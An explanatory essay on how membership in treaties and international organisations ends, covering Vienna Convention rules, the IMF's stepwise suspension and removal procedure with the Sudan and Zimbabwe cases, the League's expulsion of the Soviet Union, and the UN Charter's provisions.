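# Withdrawal and expulsion rights in multilateral treaties and international organisations

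## How membership ends: the basic law

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among three or more states. Many such treaties also set up an international organisation, a body with its own organs and budget, whose members are the states that join. International law has rules on how membership ends, both when a state wants to leave and when a state breaks its commitments but wants to stay.

In November 1995 Nigeria executed the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, and the Commonwealth, an association mostly of Britain and its former colonies, suspended Nigeria's membership. The other members could then have restored Nigeria to full standing and kept arguing with it, maintained the suspension, or tried to expel it, although the Commonwealth had no expulsion clause. Nigeria could also have left before they decided. *On Expelling Nigeria from the Commonwealth* (2016), a legal study of the episode, finds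 that the Commonwealth had the power to expel Nigeria but advises against using it, partly because expulsion would have left Nigeria free to behave as it liked.

The vocabulary is fairly settled. Withdrawal, which many treaties call denunciation, is a member's own act of ending its participation. Suspension takes away some or all of a member's rights for a time, often the right to vote, while its membership and duties continue. Expulsion is a decision by the organisation to end a membership against the member's will. Some charters instead provide for compulsory withdrawal, in which the organisation demands that the member withdraw, with the same legal effect. The Council of Europe's charter works this way, as Völkerrechtsblog's *The question of expelling recalcitrant member states* explains, whereas the United Nations can expel directly. "Removal" is a convenient word for both expulsion and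 compulsory withdrawal. *Membership sanctions* (Buscemi, 2025) adds a milder measure, cutting off services such as technical and financial assistance, and notes that organisations use all these sanctions cautiously because they can polarise the membership.

### Leaving

The default rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which came into force in 1980 and has 119 parties by the United Nations' count. Article 42 allows a state to withdraw from a treaty only under the terms of that treaty or of the Convention.

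Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may leave a treaty in the way the treaty lays down, or at any time if all the parties consent. Every party must consent because ending a treaty deprives each of them of its rights under it, according to the commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the text from which governments negotiated the Convention.

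Article 56 deals with treaties that have no exit clause, of which the UN Charter is the best known. A party may not withdraw from such a treaty unless it is established that the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The Commission's draft had only the first exception. Some of its members had argued that certain kinds of treaty, such as alliances, carry an implied right to leave after reasonable notice, but the majority preferred to treat a treaty's character as one piece of evidence of what the parties intended. The final text allows for both views. The character of peace treaties and treaties that fix a boundary, by contrast, rules out one-sided withdrawal.

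When a treaty has no denunciation clause, it is hard to tell whether the parties intended to allow withdrawal. The Commission illustrated this with the Geneva conference on the law of the sea, where delegates voted 32 to 12, with 23 abstentions, against adding such a clause to conventions that codified existing law. Some delegates thought a right to leave made no sense in a codifying treaty, while others thought customary law (the unwritten law that grows out of state practice) already gave them one, so a delegate could have opposed the clause for either reason. Delegates also rejected the clause for a fishing convention that made entirely new law, by 25 votes to 6 with 35 abstentions.

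A state that leaves under Article 56 must give at least twelve months' notice, and its obligations continue during that period. The Commission had found six-month periods mainly in treaties that came up for regular renewal, while twelve months was more usual in treaties of indefinite duration. It chose the longer period to protect the remaining parties. Article 68 lets a state revoke its notice before it takes effect.

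Once the withdrawal takes effect, Article 70 frees the state from any further performance of the treaty. It does not cancel accrued rights and obligations, meaning those that arose earlier, so a state that leaves with unpaid contributions still owes them. The state also keeps any duties it has under other international law, even if the treaty repeated them (Article 43). All of Article 70 is subject to the treaty's own terms, so drafters can expand or reduce the rights and obligations that survive withdrawal.

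### Responding to a breach

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the other parties end a treaty with a state only if that state has committed a material breach, which means either an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In its commentary, the International Law Commission explains that it chose "material" because "fundamental" might have covered only the central promises, and a state may have joined largely because of an ancillary one.

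The parties' options under Article 60(2) depend on how many of them act together:

- All the other parties, if unanimous, may suspend the treaty or end it, either between themselves and the violator or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator, but may not end it.
- Any other party may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position.

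The last option is meant for disarmament treaties. Without it, a state that rearmed in response to a neighbour's rearmament would breach its obligations to all the parties that had complied. For ordinary treaties, the Commission thought a state acting alone should only be able to suspend the treaty, because the remaining parties also have interests in it and suspension normally protects the injured state adequately.

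Suspending a treaty is different from suspending a member of an organisation. When states suspend a treaty between themselves, Article 72 releases them from performing it towards each other during the suspension. A suspended member of an organisation loses rights but must still meet its obligations. Drafters who want suspension to remove a party's rights but not its obligations must say so in the treaty.

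The violator has no vote, because Article 60 requires the unanimous agreement of only the *other* parties. The threshold is still very high. In a treaty with 100 parties, the other 99 must all agree, so a single ally of the violator can block them.

The Convention's procedure adds further delay. Under Article 65, a state that relies on one of the Convention's grounds must notify the other parties in writing of the measure it proposes and its reasons. They then have at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. If any party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they do not reach one within twelve months, any of them can start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General (Article 66).

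The Commission had good reason to be cautious. It had studied how states denounced treaties for breach and found that in many cases the government had decided to leave for other reasons and alleged a violation as a pretext. Some members wanted to allow termination for breach only if disputes had to go to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. The Commission settled for the procedural safeguards that became Article 65.

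### Why organisations write their own rules

These rules do not provide a procedure for expelling a member. Article 60 governs treaty relations between states, but an organisation also has seats, votes, a budget and staff. The Convention does not specify which organ should decide to take away a member's seat, or by what majority. Mańko (2023) reports in *Suspension and expulsion of states from international organisations* that some experts nonetheless argue that members could remove a violator by using Article 60 to end the founding treaty with respect to it. This would still require unanimity.

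Article 60(4) of the Convention preserves any clause on breach that a treaty already contains. Article 5 is broader and applies the Convention to an organisation's founding treaty "without prejudice to any relevant rules of the organization". An organisation's own rule on exit or removal therefore prevails, and the Convention's rules apply only if it has none.

Arsanjani, in *Are there Limits to the Dynamic Interpretation of the Constitution and Statutes*, traces how the exception for an organisation's own rules came about. The 1963 draft made only the articles on termination, suspension and withdrawal subject to an organisation's "established rules". The United States agreed with the principle but worried that an organisation might use an established rule to ignore those articles altogether. The Commission instead widened the exception to the whole Convention. At the Vienna conference, several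 delegations wanted to delete it. Wilfred Jenks, speaking for the International Labour Organization, defended it and took an organisation's "relevant rules" to include its established practice as well as its written charter. On this reading, an organisation with no expulsion clause might still rely on its past practice to remove a member.

So drafters have strong reasons to replace the defaults. A state that wants to be able to leave should not have to prove what the founders intended, and members who want to remove a violator will rarely have every other member's support. By 1966 the Commission had observed that most modern treaties either ran for a short or renewable term or let a party leave on notice, but some founding treaties have no clause for removing a member.

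### Expulsion without a clause

Lawyers disagree about whether an organisation may expel a member when its charter has no expulsion clause. The standard example is the Organization of American States (OAS), whose 1948 charter contained no membership sanctions. In January 1962, after the Cuban revolution, the foreign ministers of the member states declared that Cuba's government had "placed itself outside the inter-American system" and excluded it from taking part. Not every member accepted that the ministers had the power to do this. The lawyer Charles Fenwick defended the decision, arguing that an organisation has an implied right to expel a member that violates its founding document (summarised in Dzehtsiarou and Coffey, *Suspension and Expulsion of Members of the Council of Europe*, 2019).

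The best judicial support for Fenwick's side came nine years later, in the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*. South Africa had governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League of Nations mandate. The UN General Assembly declared the mandate terminated because of South Africa's violations. South Africa argued that the League had no power to revoke mandates, so the UN could not have inherited one. The Court held that the right to end a treaty for breach comes from general international law, so a treaty's silence does not exclude it. The only exception it made was for provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people. It also rejected the argument that South Africa had to agree, because a wrongdoer's consent cannot reasonably be required.

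Briggs, in *Unilateral Denunciation of Treaties*, objected that the Court produced no evidence for this general right. The Commission's commentary partly supports this objection. It describes state practice as little help in determining how far the right extends, but also records that the great majority of jurists accepted some such right.

Namibia is also hard to apply to expulsion because membership differs from a mandate, which was a task that the League had entrusted to a state and supervised. The Court relied on the UN's role as the League's successor in that supervision. Opponents of an implied power can also argue that states consent to the charter they sign, and that founders who wanted an expulsion clause had plenty of models to copy. Arsanjani's account of UN practice supports their position. UN organs have read their powers broadly for decades, but they have been careful with provisions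 that limit them, and new terms for excluding or suspending members would need a formal amendment of the Charter.

The case for an implied power is therefore strongest where all the other members agree, because Article 60 already lets them end their treaty relations with a violator. It is much weaker where a majority acts over other members' objections. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey do not take a side on Cuba, but they think an expulsion is far more legitimate when the treaty text provides for it. The American states seem to have drawn a similar lesson, since they later amended the OAS charter to allow the suspension of a member whose democratic government has been overthrown by force.

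### What a removal clause has to settle

Anyone drafting such a clause must decide what grounds it requires, which body decides and by what vote, what hearing the member gets, and which rights and obligations continue after the member leaves.

Grounds vary a lot. In the regional charters that Hardt and Sasley (2018) compare, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations refers to a serious breach of its charter or non-compliance, while the African Union's ground is a government that came to power by unconstitutional means. The European Union requires a serious and persistent breach of its principles. A persistent breach is one that continues after a warning and time to comply. It takes longer to establish than a single grave act, but is harder to allege as a pretext.

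The decision to expel a member may belong to the full membership, to a smaller council or to both in turn. Most drafters who want a usable power seek a threshold below unanimity, usually a qualified majority. A qualified majority is any threshold above a simple majority, counted by members or by weighted votes. A lower threshold makes expulsion easier to carry out and to abuse.

The hearing lets the accused member learn of the complaint in time and answer it before the vote. Article 65 provides a limited version of this by requiring written notice and allowing three months for objections. South Africa argued in the Namibia case that the General Assembly should have investigated the facts in detail first. The Court disagreed, but only because its earlier rulings had already established that South Africa refused to report and to accept supervision. An organisation without court findings to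 rely on would have to establish the facts another way.

Under Article 70, a former member still owes the debts it incurred before leaving, but the article sets no timetable for payment and names no body to collect them. The other members also can no longer press it to pay by suspending its vote.

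## The International Monetary Fund: free exit and a stepwise path to removal

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to member governments that run short of foreign currency. A member in breach may therefore owe the others a lot of money, and they lose much of their leverage over it if they expel it. Article XXVI of the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, gives members an unusually free right to leave and sets out a slow, stepwise procedure for removing them.

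### Leaving at once

Section 1 of Article XXVI allows any member to withdraw at any time by sending the Fund a written notice. The member does not have to give a reason. The withdrawal takes effect on the day the notice arrives, whereas the Vienna Convention's default is twelve months' notice. The founders also required every member to accept any change to this right, while most amendments need acceptance by only three-fifths of the members with 85% of the voting power.

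A member can leave quickly, but it still owes its debts. Under Section 3, the Fund stops its normal operations in the departing member's currency, and the two sides settle all their accounts by agreement "with reasonable despatch". If they cannot agree promptly, the annex Schedule J governs the settlement. Three arbitrators decide any dispute. The Fund and the former member each choose one, and the President of the International Court of Justice appoints the third unless the parties agree otherwise.

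The departing member must also settle its special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that the Fund creates and allocates to members. It owes the Fund an amount equal to its total allocations minus the SDRs it still holds, so a country that has spent its SDRs owes the Fund money when it leaves.

Cuba, for example, drew $25 million from the Fund in September 1958, a few months before Fidel Castro took power, and the Fund repeatedly postponed repayment. According to the IMF's *Digging a Hole, Filling It In*, a chapter of the Fund's official history, the Managing Director issued a formal complaint in 1963 and began the procedure for cutting Cuba off from loans. Cuba ended the procedure by withdrawing in 1964. It still owed the money, but the sum was modest and Cuba chose to repay it over the rest of the decade.

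### The steps to removal

Section 2 sets out three measures, in order of severity:

1. If a member fails to fulfil any of its obligations, the Fund may declare it ineligible to use the Fund's general resources, the main pool of money for loans.
2. If the member persists after a "reasonable period", the Fund may suspend its voting rights by 70% of the total voting power. The same majority can end the suspension at any time.
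3. If the member still persists after another reasonable period, the Board of Governors may require it to withdraw. A majority of the Governors must agree, and they must hold 85% of the total voting power.

The Board of Governors has one Governor for each member, usually its finance minister or central bank head. A smaller Executive Board handles most business, including suspensions. Many of its directors each represent a group of countries.

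The Fund can act on broader grounds than the parties to a treaty can under the Vienna Convention, which requires a material breach. A member's failure to fulfil "any" obligation is enough to start the process. The member is protected by the repeated requirement that its failure persist.

The Articles do not define a reasonable period. For unpaid debts, the Fund has partly filled the gap with a timetable. *Carrots and Sticks*, the chapter on the 1990s in the IMF's official history, lists its eleven steps. New borrowing stops as soon as a payment is late. The Managing Director issues a formal complaint after two months, and the Executive Board declares the member ineligible within twelve. Seven months later, the Board considers a declaration of noncooperation, a public censure that Article XXVI does not mention. The Board may suspend the member's votes only after a further reasonable period.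 A member that stops paying can therefore usually expect to keep its votes for more than a year and a half, and the Fund turns to removal only after trying everything else. The timetable is indicative, and the Fund has often moved far more slowly.

Before taking any of the three measures, the Fund must tell the member about the complaint in reasonable time and give it an adequate opportunity to answer, both orally and in writing. The IMF's *The Third Amendment* reprints two related rules from March 1993. Rule K-6 makes the Executive Board responsible for the hearing before a suspension. Under Rule K-7, if a suspended member asks for its voting rights back and the Board refuses, the member must receive a written report on what it still has to do.

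The member argues its case before the same body that will vote on it. If it disputes what an obligation means, the Executive Board decides, with an appeal to the Board of Governors. The Articles provide for independent arbitration only when a member has left or the Fund is being wound up.

Under Schedule L, nobody may cast a suspended member's votes in any organ of the Fund. Its Governor leaves office, as does any Executive Director who represents it alone. The member takes no part in most amendments to the Articles, but it still takes part in those that need every member's acceptance, so the others cannot abolish its right to leave while it is suspended. It may also send a representative to meetings of the main boards when they consider a request it has made or a matter that particularly affects it.

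### Who can block a removal

Votes at the Fund depend mainly on each member's quota, the amount it subscribes. In April 2017, the United States held 16.53% of the votes, Japan 6.16% and China 6.09%, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017). These shares have changed little since. The latest general quota increase does not change the US share or veto, as the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* explains.

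Removal requires 85% of total voting power, so members holding more than 15% can block it. Only the United States can do this alone. Japan and China together have 12.25% and would need partners with almost three percentage points more. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because under the Articles the 85% is a share of all votes, not just those cast.

A removal also needs the agreement of a majority of the Governors, which gives small members a separate way to block it. The IMF has 191 members, so at least 96 Governors must agree, and 96 small countries could together block an expulsion that every large economy wanted.

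Suspension is much harder to block. Blocking it takes more than 30% of the votes, and the United States, Japan and China together have only 28.78%.

Schedule L also takes a suspended member's votes out of the total, which raises every other member's share. If the suspended member held a share *s* of the votes, a member with share *v* now has *v* / (1 − *s*). The table applies this formula to the 2017 figures, using Moldova as an example of a small member (3,189 votes, or about 0.06%).

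| Share of the total vote | Nobody suspended | Moldova suspended | China suspended | United States suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.53% | 16.54% | 17.60% | none |
| Japan | 6.16% | 6.16% | 6.56% | 7.38% |
| China | 6.09% | 6.09% | none | 7.30% |

Suspending a small member has almost no effect on the later vote to remove it, but suspending the United States would end its veto. Article XXVI does not bar an accused member from voting, so the United States can normally veto its own removal. Once the other members had suspended it, they would need 85% of the remaining 83.47% to remove it. That is 70.95% of the original total, barely more than the 70% they would already have gathered for the suspension. Japan and China could not block the removal by themselves, because together they would then hold 14.68% of the votes, just short of a veto.

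The suspension step therefore took away, at least on paper, the United States' power to protect itself from removal. It is hard to imagine the other members using the step against the Fund's largest shareholder, which can still veto the removal of any other member.

### Poland leaves and Czechoslovakia is forced out

Poland was one of two Soviet allies that left the Fund in its first decade, each by a different route. In March 1950 its ambassador in Washington wrote to the Managing Director to announce its withdrawal, calling the Fund "a submissive instrument of the Government of the United States". The IMF's *Toward Universal Membership* attributes the decision to Soviet pressure. Poland needed nobody's approval to leave, and it rejoined in 1986.

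Czechoslovakia stayed but withheld the information the Fund needed to evaluate its exchange rate policy. The Fund required Czechoslovakia to withdraw at the end of 1954, and it remains the only member the Fund has removed.

The rules were looser then, as the original 1944 text, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, had no suspension step. After a reasonable period of persistent failure, a majority of the Governors could remove a member if they represented a simple majority of the total voting power. The United States started with about a third of the votes, so it could neither carry nor block such a decision alone. The hearing clause was almost identical to today's. It entitled Czechoslovakia to timely notice of the complaint and a chance to answer orally and in writing, before the Fund declared it ineligible and again before the Governors voted on its removal.

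The evidence from the Cold War is mixed on whether a threshold of half the votes is easy to abuse in a divided organisation, though members had a motive to abuse it. Between 1950 and 1954 Czechoslovakia itself moved several times to expel China, whose seat the Nationalist government in Taiwan held. Poland, India and Yugoslavia each backed at least one of these attempts, and all of them failed. Czechoslovakia had committed a real breach, but the low threshold meant that the Soviet Union's few allies in the Fund had no hope of protecting one of their own by voting together.

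Removal did not get the Fund the missing data. It also left Yugoslavia, which was largely independent of Moscow, as the only member behind the Iron Curtain. The members later raised the threshold for removal to 85%.

### Why the members added suspension

Until 1992 the Fund could declare a member ineligible for loans or expel it, with no formal sanction in between. This mattered little while members paid on time. By the end of 1989, however, eleven countries had been in arrears for at least 15 months, and more than 14% of the Fund's outstanding credit was effectively nonperforming.

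Declaring these countries ineligible had little practical effect, because a member with overdue payments could not borrow anyway. Expulsion would have made the debts nearly impossible to collect, so the Fund had no usable threats left.

Yusuf Nimatallah, the Saudi director, proposed in 1986 that the Fund should be able to suspend a member's votes. Directors from developing countries strongly opposed the idea, and it lapsed. In 1989 a deeply divided Executive Board settled for public censure. The United States revived the proposal in 1990. Its director, Thomas Dawson, argued that a country that does not meet the obligations of membership should not enjoy its rights, and that a voice and a vote are among the most basic.

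That argument did not win over enough members, but tying the amendment to an increase in quotas did. The Fund badly needed the increase after eight years of heavy lending, and almost all members wanted it. The United States, which could block the increase, refused to let it take effect until the members had ratified the amendment. In mid-1990 the Board of Governors approved the amendment with the votes of 61% of the members, who held 79% of the voting power.

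The IMF's history describes lasting bitterness over these "strong-arm tactics". Ratification, which needed 85% of the voting power, was slower. By April 1992 the members that had ratified held just over two-thirds of the voting power. The main holdout was the United States, where the legislation was stuck in Congress. It ratified in the last week of October, and the Third Amendment came into force on 11 November 1992. Adding the sanction to the treaty had taken nearly three years of bargaining, even though the largest shareholder was pressing for it and the Fund's finances were at stake.

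### Sudan

Sudan was the first member whose votes the Fund suspended, in August 1993. It had fallen behind on its payments in 1984, as civil war broke out, and the Fund had declared it ineligible in February 1986. In September 1990 the Executive Board declared that Sudan was not cooperating. The Board had given it two extra months because many directors thought it was trying but lacked the means.

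By 1992 Sudan owed the Fund more than $1.5 billion, all of it overdue. Interest and related charges came to over $60 million a year, or about a fifth of Sudan's export earnings. Donors who might have helped had cut their aid in response to General Umar al-Bashir's conduct of the civil war and his support for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Sudan's payments to the Fund dwindled in the first half of 1993.

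Sudan used its right to be heard by sending its finance minister and central bank governor to the Executive Board meeting of 6 August 1993, where they asked for understanding and promised cooperation. Their appeal moved the directors, but most still held the government responsible. The directors for four groups of countries voted against suspension, and those for China, France and Russia abstained. India's director tried to postpone the decision and, when that failed, "very reluctantly supported" it. Suspension required 70% of the voting power and passed with 71.6%.

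Losing its voting rights had no visible effect on Sudan's payments for several months. In April 1994 the Managing Director issued another complaint, this time as a step towards removal. The government then promised to do whatever was necessary to stop the procedure, and agreed to pay substantially more. Its arrears peaked that November and then began to fall very slowly.

In February 1996, after Sudan's payments had become irregular, the Fund again threatened to remove the country. Stanley Fischer, the Fund's second-in-command, told the Executive Board that the Fund would lose credibility if the Board recommended removal and the Governors' vote fell short of the required 85%, but would lose any chance of getting its money back if the removal went through. The Board then announced unanimously that it expected to recommend removal unless Sudan strengthened its cooperation by 2 August.

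Sudan did enough to avoid removal. In August 1999 the Executive Board withdrew its declaration of noncooperation and planned to restore Sudan's voting rights, which it did in 2000. Only the United States voted against easing the sanctions. It could veto a removal, but it could not block this decision, which needed a 70% majority.

Sudan still owed SDR 1,132 million at the end of 1999, more than it had owed ten years earlier. In a 2021 staff report, the IMF put the arrears at SDR 965 million, a fall of only 15% in over two decades. The threat of removal stopped the debt from growing and secured small, regular payments, but most of the debt remained unpaid.

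### Zimbabwe

The Fund moved much faster against Zimbabwe, which fell into arrears in 2001. It suspended Zimbabwe's votes in June 2003 and opened the removal procedure that December, less than three years after the first missed payments, compared with about ten years for Sudan. The Executive Board then put off a decision several times while Zimbabwe made payments, and in early 2006 Zimbabwe cleared its arrears to the Fund's general account.

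Zimbabwe still owed money to a separate trust through which the Fund lends cheaply to poor countries. Arrears to a trust carry less legal risk. The IMF's history notes that in the 1980s arrears to an earlier trust were not formally a cause for restricting a member's access to the Fund's general resources. Zimbabwe therefore paid only the debt that could have led to its removal, which is about the clearest evidence on record that the threat of removal worked.

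Zimbabwe's 2006 payment ended the removal procedure but not the suspension of its voting rights, which it regained only in 2010. A suspension lasts until members with 70% of the voting power agree to lift it, even if the member has paid the debt that led to it. Sudan had recovered its votes while it still owed over SDR 1 billion. The Fund had decided in 1999 that it could restore a cooperating member's votes before the debt was cleared. This gives a country that cannot pay in full a reason to pay something, but it also makes the return of its votes depend on the other members' opinion of its policies.

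### What makes members pay

By 2008, all but two of the arrears cases of the 1990s had been cleared. The IMF's history attributes this to a combination of "carrots" and "sticks". A rival explanation is that members pay when they need new credit and can get it, and that the threats add little. Most of the evidence in the history supports the rival explanation, even though the Fund had good reason to present its sanctions as a success.

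Eight of the eleven countries with long-standing arrears at the end of 1989 cleared them by December 1995. None of the eight had lost its votes or even received a declaration of noncooperation. Guyana, Honduras and Panama had paid before the Third Amendment came into force. The prospect of suspension may have influenced the other five.

They also paid largely with borrowed or donated money. Guyana owed $140 million in 1990 and contributed $600,000 from its own reserves. Grants and a bridge loan covered the rest, and new Fund lending on the same day helped repay the bridge loan. Zambia cleared over $1.2 billion in December 1995 with one-day loans from eleven donors, which it then repaid with new Fund loans of about the same size.

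Zambia, Peru and Sierra Leone used the rights approach, under which a member in arrears followed an economic programme supervised by the Fund for a few years and earned the right to a new loan of up to roughly the amount it owed. When Peru completed its programme in 1993, its total debt to the Fund hardly changed, but it now had seven to ten years to repay it. In substance the Fund had rescheduled the debt, although it took care to keep the old and new loans formally separate.

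Governments that stopped paying the Fund often did so because they expected nothing more from it. Vietnam had enough gold to keep up its payments in 1984, but stopped after the Fund refused it a new loan. Peru and Sudan fell behind on their payments to the Fund while they paid other lenders. Sudan's officials explained that the World Bank was lending the country more than it collected, while the Fund did not promise to do the same.

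Politics can also affect a member's access to credit, however. By late 1991 France and Japan had assembled donors who were ready to clear Vietnam's arrears, and most of the Executive Board wanted a settlement, but US opposition delayed it until 1993. The United States could keep Vietnam cut off from IMF credit without a vote under Article XXVI because the donors would not proceed without US support.

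Financial penalties were a weak deterrent. From 1985 to January 1991 the Fund imposed about $312 million in extra charges on late payers and collected only about $55 million. The unpaid charges added to the arrears, and in 1992 the Fund suspended the charges for all existing cases.

The case for the stepwise procedure therefore rests mainly on Sudan and Zimbabwe. Both governments paid more once removal became a real prospect, and their need for credit explains this poorly. Sudan had no donors willing to help it, and Zimbabwe's repayment in 2006 did not lead to new Fund loans. Both governments may have hoped that paying would eventually let them borrow again, so the two explanations cannot be fully separated. But the timing in Sudan suggests that the threat of removal mattered, because the government reacted within weeks to the complaint that threatened its membership, after months in which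 losing its votes had made little difference.

Suspension on its own has a weaker record. Liberia lost its votes in March 2003, at the end of a long civil war. It cleared its arrears in 2008 with help from donors, two years after an elected president took office. The return of a working government explains this better than the suspension does. The Fund could not proceed against Somalia because the country had no recognised government after 1991 to receive or answer a complaint.

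These comparisons somewhat understate the effect of the Fund's escalating measures, because it uses the harshest ones on the countries least able or willing to pay. They also leave out any member that paid on time because it feared the consequences. New long-term arrears became rarer after the early 1990s, but the Fund also began assessing each borrower's ability to repay before lending in 1990, which could account for much of the improvement.

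## The League of Nations, the United Nations and the World Health Organization

The IMF could threaten to cut off its members' credit, but organisations that work for peace or public health have less to withhold. Their founders also disagreed about whether a state should be able to leave at all. The League of Nations, which began work in 1920 after the First World War, had clauses for both withdrawal and expulsion. The Charter of its successor, the United Nations, allows expulsion but gives the great powers a veto over it, and does not mention withdrawal. The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has no clause for either.

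### Leaving the League

The founding treaty of the League of Nations, the Covenant (1919), allowed a member to withdraw after two years' notice, provided it had fulfilled all its international obligations by the time it left. Taken literally, this condition would have prevented states that had broken the Covenant from leaving. The League did not enforce it against Japan, which gave notice in March 1933 after the League refused to recognise the Japanese puppet state in Manchuria. Japan's membership ended two years later, although its army was still in Manchuria.

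The long notice period was meant to keep a departing member bound and give it time to reconsider, but most governments stopped attending as soon as they had sent the notice. Spain was an exception. It gave notice in September 1926, in a quarrel over permanent seats on the League's Council, and came back in March 1928, a few months before its withdrawal would have taken effect. Brazil left over the same quarrel and did not return. Of the 63 countries that belonged to the League at some point, 17 gave notice and left, among them Germany in 1933 and Italy in 1937.

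Article 16(4) allowed the Council to expel a member for violating any covenant of the League. All the other members represented on the Council had to agree, and the accused member had no vote. The ground for expulsion was as broad as the IMF's "any obligation", but the Covenant did not require the breach to persist and set no warning or waiting period.

### The expulsion of the Soviet Union

The League used this power once. Soviet troops invaded Finland on 30 November 1939, and Finland appealed to the League on 3 December. The next day the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, replied that the Soviet Union was not at war with Finland and had a friendship treaty with the "Democratic Republic of Finland", a government of Finnish communists that Moscow had just set up in a village near the border. He said the Soviet Union would therefore not attend any meeting on the appeal.

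The Assembly, in which every member had a seat, met anyway and appointed a committee. On 11 December the committee sent Moscow a telegram urging both sides to stop fighting and negotiate, and gave the Soviet government until the following evening to answer (League of Nations, 1939). Molotov declined. On 14 December the Assembly condemned the invasion and referred the question of Soviet membership to the Council. The Council expelled the Soviet Union the same day, eleven days after Finland's appeal.

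Gross (1945), in *Was the Soviet Union Expelled From the League of Nations?*, records that Argentina's delegate threatened on 13 December to leave the League unless it expelled the Soviet Union. Cremins (1939), Ireland's representative in Geneva, reported to Dublin in *Extracts from a report from Francis T. Cremins to Joseph P. Walshe* that Finland itself cared less about expulsion than about getting help. He added that the organisers had "cleverly managed" the procedure and waived the ordinary rules where it suited them.

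Seven Council members voted for expulsion: Britain, France, Belgium, Bolivia, the Dominican Republic, Egypt and South Africa. China, Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia abstained. Iran, Peru and the Soviet Union were absent. The official Soviet response, in Moscow News' *Appraisal by Authoritative Soviet Circles Of Dec. 14 Resolution* (1939), counted 15 Council members and called the decision the work of a minority. The names add up to 14, so seven was exactly half. Its stronger objection was that Bolivia, Egypt and South Africa had received their seats from the Assembly on the eve of the vote.

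Whether seven votes were enough depends on how Article 16(4) is read. Under Article 5, ordinary Council decisions needed the agreement of all the members represented "at the meeting", and by the League's practice an abstention did not count against unanimity. Article 16(4) instead required the agreement of all the other members represented on the Council. Gross cites several leading commentaries from before 1939 that took this to mean that every other Council member had to be present and vote in favour. On that reading, the expulsion needed 13 votes, six more than it received.

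The textual argument for the stricter reading is good, because the drafters used "at the meeting" in one article but not in the other. The Council's president read Article 16(4) aloud before the vote. But no court ruled on the question, and the Soviet Union ridiculed the decision without trying to overturn it.

The Soviet Union had a chance to be heard, but a poor one. New Zealand's official report on the session, held by the National Library of New Zealand, argued that the telegram of 11 December disposed of any complaint that Moscow had not been notified. The telegram did notify Moscow of the proceedings, but it dealt only with a ceasefire and mediation and did not mention expulsion, so Moscow would have had to guess that its membership was at stake. The omission probably made no difference, because Molotov had refused to attend before the committee existed.

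The League then treated the refusal as a second offence. The draft resolution, cabled to Washington in *The Consul General at Geneva (Tittmann) to the Secretary of State*, accused the Soviet Union of ignoring two invitations and thereby breaching its duty to let the League examine the dispute. The Council resolution of the League of Nations (1939) presented the expulsion as the Soviet Union's own doing, concluding that it had "placed itself outside the League", the same formula that the American states later used against Cuba.

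The expulsion did little to help Finland. The war continued until March 1940, when Finland gave up a large part of its territory. The Soviet Union had responded to the expulsion by saying that the Covenant no longer bound it and that it now had "its hands free". But it had invaded Finland while the Covenant still bound it, so the loss of legal restraint made little practical difference. The League had also treated similar cases very differently. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League imposed economic sanctions but never moved to expel it.

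In October 1944, while the Allies were planning a new organisation, a Soviet journal cited by Gross defended the demand that the great powers act only unanimously against an aggressor. The journal wrote that it was hard to forget how the League had spared Italy and Poland but expelled the Soviet Union.

### What the UN Charter allows

The founders of the UN accepted the Soviet demand in substance, and the United States wanted a veto too. The United Nations Charter gives five states permanent seats on the 15-member Security Council: China, France, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. The Charter has three sanctions that affect membership rights:

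| Sanction | Ground | Decision | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of rights (Article 5) | Security Council has already taken preventive or enforcement action against the member | General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation | Yes |
| Expulsion (Article 6) | Persistent violation of the Charter's principles | General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation | Yes |
| Loss of the vote in the General Assembly (Article 19) | Arrears equal to at least two full years' contributions | Automatic, unless the Assembly grants an exception | No |

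A recommendation to expel a member needs nine votes in the Security Council, with no permanent member voting against. The General Assembly, where each member has one vote, must then approve it by two-thirds of those present and voting. Unlike the League's Council, the Security Council lets a member vote on its own expulsion. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and expulsion falls under a different chapter. Some lawyers argued after 2022 that Russia would have to abstain on its own expulsion, but the text does not support that reading.

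Article 5 of the UN Charter almost reverses the order of the IMF's steps, because the Security Council must already have acted against a member before the General Assembly can suspend it. Only the Security Council can then restore the member's rights, so a single permanent member could keep a state suspended indefinitely.

The Charter also has no hearing clause like the IMF's. Article 31 lets a state that is not on the Security Council take part in a discussion, without a vote, if the Council considers that the state's interests are specially affected, so the Council decides whether an accused state may speak.

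Article 19 has no veto because the founders tied the loss of a member's vote to the size of its debt. It still proved hard to apply to a great power. By late 1964 the Soviet Union had crossed the two-year threshold by refusing to pay for peacekeeping operations that it considered illegal. The United States insisted that the Soviet Union lose its vote. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly held almost its entire 1964–65 session without a formal vote, adopting what it could by consensus. In August 1965 the United States dropped its demand.

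### A Charter without an exit

The Charter's drafters at San Francisco in 1945 knew the League's withdrawal clause and chose not to copy it. Many thought the clause had made leaving too respectable, and they also worried that a state would threaten to leave to get its way. A committee of the conference explained the omission in a statement that still allowed for withdrawal. It said that a member's highest duty was to continue cooperating, but that the organisation would not compel a member to stay if "exceptional circumstances" drove it to withdraw. The committee's examples included the organisation proving unable to keep the peace and an amendment to the Charter that a member could not accept.

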